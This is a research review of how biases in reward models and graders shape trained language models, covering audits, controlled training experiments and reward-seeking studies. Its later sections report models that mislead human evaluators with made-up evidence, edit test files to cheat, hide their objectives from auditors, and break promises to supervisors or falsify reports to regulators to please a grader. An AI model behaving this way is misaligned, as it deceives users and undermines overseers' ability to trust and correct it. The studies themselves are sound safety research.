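ArmoRM-8B got different results on two tests of gender bias. Winogender uses sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and changes only the pronoun. ArmoRM-8B scored "she" above "he" in 51% of these pairs, which is nearly even. On StereoSet, it favoured the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the most of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The results can differ because a reward model could score "he" higher for surgeons and "she" higher for nurses and still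 come out even on pronouns overall.

Results also depended on the prompt. Skywork-8B favoured "he" in 73% of the pronoun pairs, but this fell to 61% when the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence. Changing only the batch size used for scoring changed 2% to 20% of the pronoun results, because some of the score gaps were tiny. The StereoSet results were more stable, and with a new instruction the leanings on gender, profession and race kept their direction wherever they differed from zero.

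In a test of everyday morality, a reward model's accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. The first prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, and the "answer" was a description of the action. INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked reward model in the audit, scored the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in only 39% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers changed the prompt to a request to describe an acceptable action, the figure rose to 99.6%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the reward model favoured wrongdoing.

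### Whose opinions score highest

Many opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so auditors compare reward models with the views of different groups. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world talked to chatbots and rated the answers. For each of nine reward models, the researchers calculated how often it ranked two answers in the same order as the person who had rated them. They then compared these rates between groups defined by nine attributes, including age, religion and location.

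The widest gap between two religious groups ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and the widest gap between genders ranged from 1 to 6. Taking the widest gap exaggerates the differences when there are many small groups, as there are for religion. The religious differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine reward models, but not for the ninth, which had a gap of 10 points. A gap could also arise without any bias against a group's views. People in PRISM rated answers in their own conversations, so some groups may have asked questions where anyone's choices would be harder to predict.

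Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the rewards. Among the religious categories, non-religious perspectives scored highest, averaging −6.3, compared with −7.1 for Muslim and −7.2 for Buddhist perspectives. White perspectives scored higher than those of any other ethnic group. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to who supplies preference data, but this remains a guess because developers rarely document who those people are. The test also depends on how well a language model can imitate members of a group, since a low score may reflect poor writing if, for example, its imitation of a Buddhist is a caricature.

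*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with people's answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle turned the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, and measured how far the percentages were from the answers of each group of respondents.

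For example, suppose a question has three ordered answers, "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The softmax converts these rewards to probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. If a group's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, matching the two distributions requires moving about 9% of the total by one step. The largest possible distance is moving the whole total by two steps, so alignment is 1 − 0.09/2, or about 0.96.

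The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with everyone's combined opinions ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. Some of this variation may come from differences in the scales of their rewards. If the rewards in the example were 10, 0 and 0, the order of the answers would be the same, but nearly all the weight would go to "agree" and alignment would fall to 0.65.

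The ranking of groups by how well they matched was more consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. People with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups tended to match worst. These results are surprising if the main problem is that raters are disproportionately educated and Western. They may arise because reward models that score every answer similarly produce evenly spread percentages, which would look most like the answers of groups whose members disagree among themselves.

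Li and colleagues' results and Elle's don't give a single account of whose opinions reward models favour, because the two studies used different reward models and questions, and one compared rankings while the other compared percentages. Elle also described a person from the target group in the prompt, but this did little to bring the scores closer to that group's views. Prompting for another point of view therefore doesn't reliably change the opinions a reward model has learned.

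### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model's values seem to come partly from the language model it is built on, though the best evidence for this concerns a preference that isn't a prejudice. When researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

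In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this difference in ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 variations of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then ranked the scores of words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and tested. Some of its words concern agency (achieving one's own goals), such as "success" and "skills", and others concern communion (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "friends".

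Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate (d = 0.40 to 0.43). The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just how high certain words score in general. For reward models built on Gemma, the ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For those built on Llama, they included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models still gave high scores to words about relationships.

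The same split appeared in the language models that the reward models were built on. Christian and colleagues measured how likely a small Gemma model and a small Llama model were to give each word as an answer. Llama leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion, both in the instruction-following versions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the split existed before any reward model training.

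They also compared the two families by running the mathematics of RLHF in reverse. If training at strength s turns a base model into a new policy by reweighting its answers, the two sets of probabilities reveal the reward:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

This works for any two language models that can produce the same answers, even if neither came from the other, so one can calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Words that both models almost never produce can have enormous ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each word by its average probability under the two models. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

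Enough human feedback might still erase the difference. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

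Other results were less encouraging. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with Llama remained after about 100,000 comparisons. A large gap between Gemma and Llama also remained in reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

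These experiments are stronger evidence about causes than the other audits because the base model varied while the preference data stayed the same. They show that a reward model's values can come from its base model rather than its raters. Those values may still be human in origin, since base models learn from text that people wrote, but choosing better raters wouldn't address that source directly. The experiments don't show that dialect prejudice or gender stereotypes are inherited in the same way. Testing that would require training reward models under the same controls, then using them to score the paired texts from the other audits.

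There is also no correct balance between freedom and love for a reward model to match. Christian and colleagues show that reward models differ because of their base models, but they don't show that either family misrepresents what people want. Developers who build on open models are therefore partly choosing values when they choose a base model, though leaderboards don't present the choice that way.

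One-word answers are convenient to audit because researchers can score every word in a model's vocabulary, but chatbots rarely give such short answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several words, and call this preliminary evidence that their results extend to longer text. In a long answer about whether to take a job far from one's family, accuracy and tone might affect the score much more than a slight preference for "freedom" over "love". Christian and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train a chatbot, so they leave open whether its users would notice any difference in the advice.

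## What controlled training experiments show

Experiments that change only the reward leave little doubt that the reward affects how a trained system behaves. They reveal less about the biases of real raters, because in most the researchers wrote the flawed reward themselves or had an AI model supply it.

### Agents trained on the wrong target

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built flawed rewards on purpose. They trained systems to control self-driving cars in simulated traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, give insulin to a patient with diabetes, and fly a plane in the video game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, making nine proxies in total. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. Others used the wrong concept, such as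 the average speed of cars instead of commuting time. One covered too small an area, measuring speed only near the point where cars join a highway.

The researchers then made the neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

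In the best-known case, the proxy rewarded average speed. A small network let its car join the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. A larger network stopped its car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. Tests of only the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they listed did at most slightly better than chance on at least one task.

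The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew, though longer training with one of them, in the video game, eventually lowered the true reward. So a wrong reward doesn't always produce bad behaviour, even in a capable system. The failures also didn't require a terrible proxy, since the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in every case the researchers checked except the speed proxy.

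Whether two of the five failures count as failures depends on whose view of the true reward one takes. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, as a poorer patient might see it. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, at about $0.32 a unit, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. In the epidemic task, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. The researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular. Some doctors would prefer the proxy in both cases. This is the problem of group values again, and the researchers settled it by choosing which reward to call true.

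### How quality rises and then falls

Developers usually train chatbots with learned reward models, whose mistakes nobody specifies in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when optimisation exploits those mistakes. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold rewards, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a language model against each of the smaller ones.

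The score from the smaller reward model kept rising. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how soon the reward model's mistakes catch up.

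As an invented example, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. Picking the best of 4 answers then raises the gold reward by 0.67. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula for best-of-N using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but it didn't yield better answers for a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

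Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of policy, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance and it exploited the reward model's mistakes no more than the smaller one did. This appears to conflict with the traffic experiments, but the results may be compatible because the traffic networks varied far more in size. A very small network may also be unable to find the strategy of stalling a car. Either way, more capable systems do not always exploit flawed rewards more.

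The experiment couldn't detect biases in the gold model, which limits what it can show about human bias. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, so if it scored flattery highly, flattering answers counted as good. The fall in quality came entirely from errors in copying those scores.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't help and may have made the decline worse.

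*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't determine. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the idealised version of this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best gain by only about 41%. According to the theory, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows faster, the policy starts to exploit errors.

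The pattern held when random errors flipped about a third of the labels. This is reassuring about careless raters, but it doesn't show what happens with biased ones, because any bias in the gold model would again have counted as correct.

### Rubrics that reward agreement by accident

The rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta is closer to how a human value might enter a reward. They tested whether a model would learn to agree with people who are wrong if an AI judge graded its answers for a desirable quality such as supportiveness.

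The researchers started with 3,602 values from a catalogue of values that appear in real conversations with AI. An AI model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For each of the 200 values rated most likely to do so, the model then looked at 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and a better one, and predicted which answer a judge devoted to that value would prefer. From the highest-scoring values, they picked 20 that differed in meaning, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony.

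Next, Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric, which usually put accuracy and frank correction first.

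The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on each of the 40 rubrics. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 according to the rubric. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the eight. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the researchers did not use the human choices in those datasets. They also trained a copy using scores from a neutral judge.

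After 1,000 steps, all the copies answered about 3,300 new messages, each containing a claim that invited agreement. The AI grader from the researchers' audit of preference data then flagged inappropriate agreement. It had matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases, and it didn't see the rubrics. The models trained on the value rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites and 37.89% for the neutral copy. The gap grew steadily:

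| Training step | Gap between value rubrics and their opposites |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

At the last step, the gap was in the same direction for all 20 values. If the rubrics made no difference and the runs were independent, this would happen about one time in a million. The largest gap, 5.98 points, was for supportiveness. The evidence for any single rubric is much weaker, because on a finer scale of agreeableness only two of the 40 trained models differed clearly from the neutral copy.

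About a third of the 2.95 points comes from the opposite rubrics, which pushed agreement below the neutral level. Compared with the neutral judge, the value rubrics added only 2 points, even though the researchers had searched thousands of values for the ones most likely to produce the effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment without that search, using 20 values picked at random. Some value rubrics increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites and others reduced it. The wording of the rubrics explains why. The self-expression rubric increased agreement because it rewarded making the user feel "understood and validated". Agreement fell with the rubric for realistic expectations, which penalised a failure to correct unrealistic assumptions. A random set of values contains some of each kind, so mixed results are what one should expect if models learn what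 a rubric rewards, including things its author didn't have in mind. The mixed results also mean that the 2.95 points can't be used to estimate how much sycophancy ordinary rubrics cause.

This experiment has the cleanest design of the sycophancy experiments because only the rubric differed within each pair. Its main limits are that it used one small model and one training method. No human rater took part in the training, so the bias comes from how someone words the rubric, describing a good quality in a way that treats disagreement as a fault.

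### Answers that convince without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to test whether training a model on approval makes it more correct or just more convincing.

One task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a problem. For the question task, the researchers trained Llama 2 against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people who checked programs in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests for each.

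The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

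| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

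Correctness hardly improved on either task. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and they often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the evaluators' tests were not used in training.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer or for a program that passed all the tests. Correctness then went up, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This comparison is better evidence about cause than the headline figures are, because it changes the reward and keeps the evaluators and the task the same.

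However, the set-up had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The language model saw only the start of it, about 480 tokens (word fragments) out of an average of roughly 5,000. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could improve only how persuasive the responses were.

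Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used votes from Chatbot Arena as the source of the reward. This time they used full passages and a newer version of Llama, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text accounts for much of the failure to learn, but the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining mistakes would still fool people. They did less work on the programming task, where the software cut off around a third of the problem descriptions.

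Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person without time to read it. The second point is fair, since people often approve summaries of documents they haven't opened. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. At least for the question task, the experiment is best taken as evidence about an extreme case, in which neither the model nor its judge can check the facts, rather than about ordinary RLHF.

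### Training for warmth, with no reward at all

Raters might cause sycophancy without favouring agreement. If they prefer a warm tone, and warmth and agreement go together in the text a model has learned from, training the model to be warmer could also make it more likely to agree with users.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested part of this idea in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five language models to give warmer responses and comparing each with its original version. The warm versions' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the problem was worst when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm versions were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. A regression in an earlier version of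 the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also links warm training to a larger rise in errors when users stated such beliefs.

These models learned by imitating warm example responses, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This method uses no reward, so the experiment can't show that rewarding warmth has the same effect. It does show that training for one pleasant trait can also produce an unwanted one. If the same thing happens in RLHF, checking whether raters prefer agreement would miss some of the sycophancy they cause. It would also mean that sycophancy in a finished chatbot may come from the example answers a developer chose, before raters compared any responses.

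### Biases that follow the base model

A rival explanation is that many biases originate even earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by training two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions with example responses, one that OLMo's developers had used and one from T5's developers. They trained each combination three times with different random settings. They could then check whether biases were more similar among models with the same base, which would suggest that biases come from pretraining, or among models trained on the same examples, which would suggest that they come from the examples.

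The researchers measured 32 biases, most of them errors of reasoning. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a judgement towards it. They might ask a model what percentage of a budget it would allocate, with or without first asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The model's score for that bias is the difference between its average answers in the two cases, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

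Models with the same base had more similar scores than models trained on the same examples. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104 on a standard measure of fit that runs from −1 to 1, while grouping them by examples scored 0.028. Only the first result was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But 0.104 is a low score, so even models with the same base differed a good deal.

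One result complicates the claim that pretraining plants the biases. People tend to accept an argument more readily if they believe its conclusion, and Itzhak and colleagues tested models for this bias using logically valid arguments. OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before instruction training, but afterwards OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the training examples, the bias in most models still went in the direction associated with their base model. So the base model seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but the bias appeared only after further training. To explain this, Itzhak and colleagues assume that the base model has a hidden bias from the start, which they did not measure.

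Itzhak and colleagues didn't use a reward, so their results don't show that RLHF has no effect on such biases. Their results also don't conflict with the rubric experiment. They asked which of two influences better accounts for the differences between finished models, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the base model fixed and asked whether the reward makes any difference. Pretraining and the reward can both matter. The neutral copy in the rubric experiment already agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, about 13 times the gap that the rubrics produced. Most of that agreement must have come from something other than the rubrics' wording, and the base model is an obvious candidate. Reward models can also inherit values from their own base models, so pretraining can influence a chatbot through both its own base model and the reward model's.

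### The size of the effects and the missing link

The effects range from about 3 points in the rubric experiment to 24 points in Wen and colleagues' question task and up to 30 in the warmth experiment. These figures measure different things, and the larger ones come from stronger interventions. The question task left the model almost no way to earn reward honestly, and the warmth experiment trained directly on the trait in question. The "40% more likely" figure for false beliefs is a relative increase, so the change in points depends on how often the original models validated such beliefs.

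The rubric experiment is the best guide to what a mildly flawed reward does, and its effect was small by the standards of the amplification theory. An increase from 36.93% to 39.88% multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.13, compared with 1.65 for training at strength 1 in the earlier worked example. But the gap was still growing when training stopped, and commercial developers train larger models for longer. Four measurements are too few to tell whether the gap would have levelled off at 4 percentage points or at 20.

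The causal link from reward to behaviour is well established, because behaviour changed when researchers changed the reward in the traffic, rubric and programming experiments. There is also decent evidence that the changed behaviour carries over to new inputs, since researchers in the rubric experiment tested the models on messages that weren't in the training data.

The evidence that raters' biases pass into the reward is much weaker. In these experiments, the flaw came from a researcher's formula, an imperfect copy of an AI judge, or an AI-written rubric. Wen and colleagues did use reward models fitted to human judgements, but they didn't vary the humans, and the missing passages prevent us from separating the raters' weaknesses from the faults in the set-up.

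A direct test would be to fit two reward models to ratings that differ only in one bias, then train a copy of the same chatbot with each. Developers could try a rough version with existing data. Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's raters leaned in opposite directions on invalid moral claims. If chatbots trained on the two datasets didn't differ on such claims, that would be strong evidence that this bias fades before it affects behaviour. A difference would be harder to attribute to the raters, because the datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

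## What experiments on advanced models show about learning to serve the grader

A model trained on a biased reward may learn more than the bias. Suppose raters prefer confident answers, even when the confidence is unjustified, and a chatbot trained on their ratings comes to sound confident. It may have copied the raters' bias by adopting a confident style. It may have learned that these raters overrate confidence, and to exploit that flaw when it expects them to judge its answers. Or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do whatever that is. Researchers call this last pattern reward-seeking. The grader can be a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests.

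Each of these earns the same reward as long as the raters keep preferring confidence. The differences appear when the model gets new information:

| What the model learned | The grader now prefers caution | The grader also likes long answers | Nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| To sound confident | Stays confident | No change | Stays confident |
| That these raters fall for confidence | Drops the trick | No change | Has no reason to use the trick |
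| To do what the grader rewards | Turns cautious | Writes longer answers | Has no grader to please |

Words like "belief" and "aim" are shorthand here for how a model's behaviour changes with information, and imply nothing about an inner life. Real models need not fit a single row. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the setting. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on habits that please users, but it might reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training.

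### A model that learned what reward models like

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that exploited its graders' flaws, as a test for auditors. They used synthetic document finetuning to teach it claims about how reward models score responses. In this method, an AI model writes thousands of articles, memos and papers as if a claim were true, and the researchers train the target model to predict the text. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the result as a model with 52 false beliefs. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise nullable types, a feature of the programming language Kotlin.

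The model came to act on these beliefs, even where it had only read about a grader's flaw and never practised exploiting it. A model that only repeats what earned reward would have no reason to add chocolate before it had been rewarded for doing so. The researchers set out to produce this behaviour, so their experiment shows that a model can learn it, but not how often ordinary training teaches it.

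They then trained the model to hide its biases and had auditors try to discover its objective. *Diff Mining* tests a newer method, which compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after its extra training. Words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" stood out, as did "AI", which pointed to the theme connecting the beliefs. The comparison needs an earlier version of the model, which outsiders often don't have.

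Auditors can also question a model directly, and developers increasingly use other AI models to do this. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a test in which these AI auditors largely failed against models trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang tried to train better ones, but their first two rewards taught the auditors to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and adding some models with nothing to hide kept false alarms rare. A small model trained this way matched the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

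### When learned cheating spreads

A faulty reward can also change behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), using realistic coding tasks where a model could earn reward by cheating. The model that learned to cheat also began to misbehave more widely, sometimes in ways that worked against human oversight. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Anthropic published a study with a similar result in August 2026.

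Misbehaviour spread less beyond the hack itself when the training instructions described the hack as permitted. The model still cheated and still earned reward for it, so the reward can't have been the whole cause of the wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues say this remedy, called inoculation prompting, works by narrowing the gap between what the developer seems to want and what earns reward. They call it a partial fix and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

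If this explanation is right, many human biases in a reward may not spread to other behavior in the same way. A model rewarded for editing the tests meant to check its code has plenty of evidence that its developers would object, but one rewarded for sounding confident, or for taking a user's side in a quarrel, has much less, because both often look like good service. The model might then keep that bad habit without becoming more willing to cheat in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result concerns cheating on code, so extending it to raters' biases is a guess.

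### How to test whom a model tries to please

A model that serves its grader and one that serves its developers behave identically when the grader and developers have the same preferences. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set up cases where preferences conflict. They made two copies of a model and used synthetic documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses more double quotes than the second, the model is following the grader's preference.

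Stating these preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources than training on documents, but models can recognise that as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users would want. Training on documents avoids stating the conflict in the prompt.

The documents have to describe the preferences of two parties because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using list comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users share the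 grader's preferences. The documents rule this out by stating that users want the opposite.

The measure compares how often each copy uses a feature. Let R₁ be the rate when the documents say that the grader wants the feature and the other party doesn't, and R₂ the rate when the documents say the reverse. Then

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Using log odds matters when a rate is already near 0% or 100% and can't move much further. A rise from 90% to 99% adds only 9 percentage points but multiplies the odds by 11.

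The researchers set up conflicts between four parties over three features of coding style that have no right answer. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each side of a conflict. These described what the parties favored but never showed an AI model complying, since a model might simply have imitated that.

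Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training each to please a different party. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For the copy trained to please graders, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the use of list comprehensions by 81 percentage points. But the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to how that copy was trained, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The result could also mean that the method overstates loyalty to graders.

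### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every feature and both directions. They then had these versions write code in 14 kinds of test.

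On average, later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or European law. Under the paper's statistical model, an increase between the earliest and latest checkpoints was virtually certain for all three pairings. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, though they should also have grown if o3 had merely become better at absorbing documents. On individual tests, the increase was clear for short Python problems but smaller and less certain for two of the other three main tests.

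Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
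|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The choice was often explicit in the late checkpoint's written reasoning. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

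The documents may have done more than change beliefs about the grader. At the early checkpoint, both versions broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. At the late checkpoint, the documents that said the grader rewarded finishing had little effect on how often the model broke the promise, so most of the gap between the two versions came from the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. This fits a model that already expected graders to reward finishing and became honest once it expected them to reward honesty.

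Some of the checkpoints' reasoning supports this interpretation. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the earliest and latest checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model deliberately ignored the user's request. The similar figures for both checkpoints also show why the researchers wanted a measure that doesn't rely on written reasoning.

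### Two more tests, with different answers

If reward-seeking is a general tendency, models that have learned to cheat should show more of it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, supplied two models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, both of which had learned to edit the files used to test their code. Højmark and colleagues ran the same procedure on them. Averaged over the three conflicts involving the grader, the gap in the use of list comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

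The documents contained nothing about test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than one trick. This is some of the better evidence in the paper, because the researchers hadn't trained these models and couldn't have shaped them to suit the method. The smaller effect in Kimi is harder to interpret. Redwood's researchers thought Kimi had learned less from the training, but the documents also described OpenAI's grader, which is less relevant to a model from another company.

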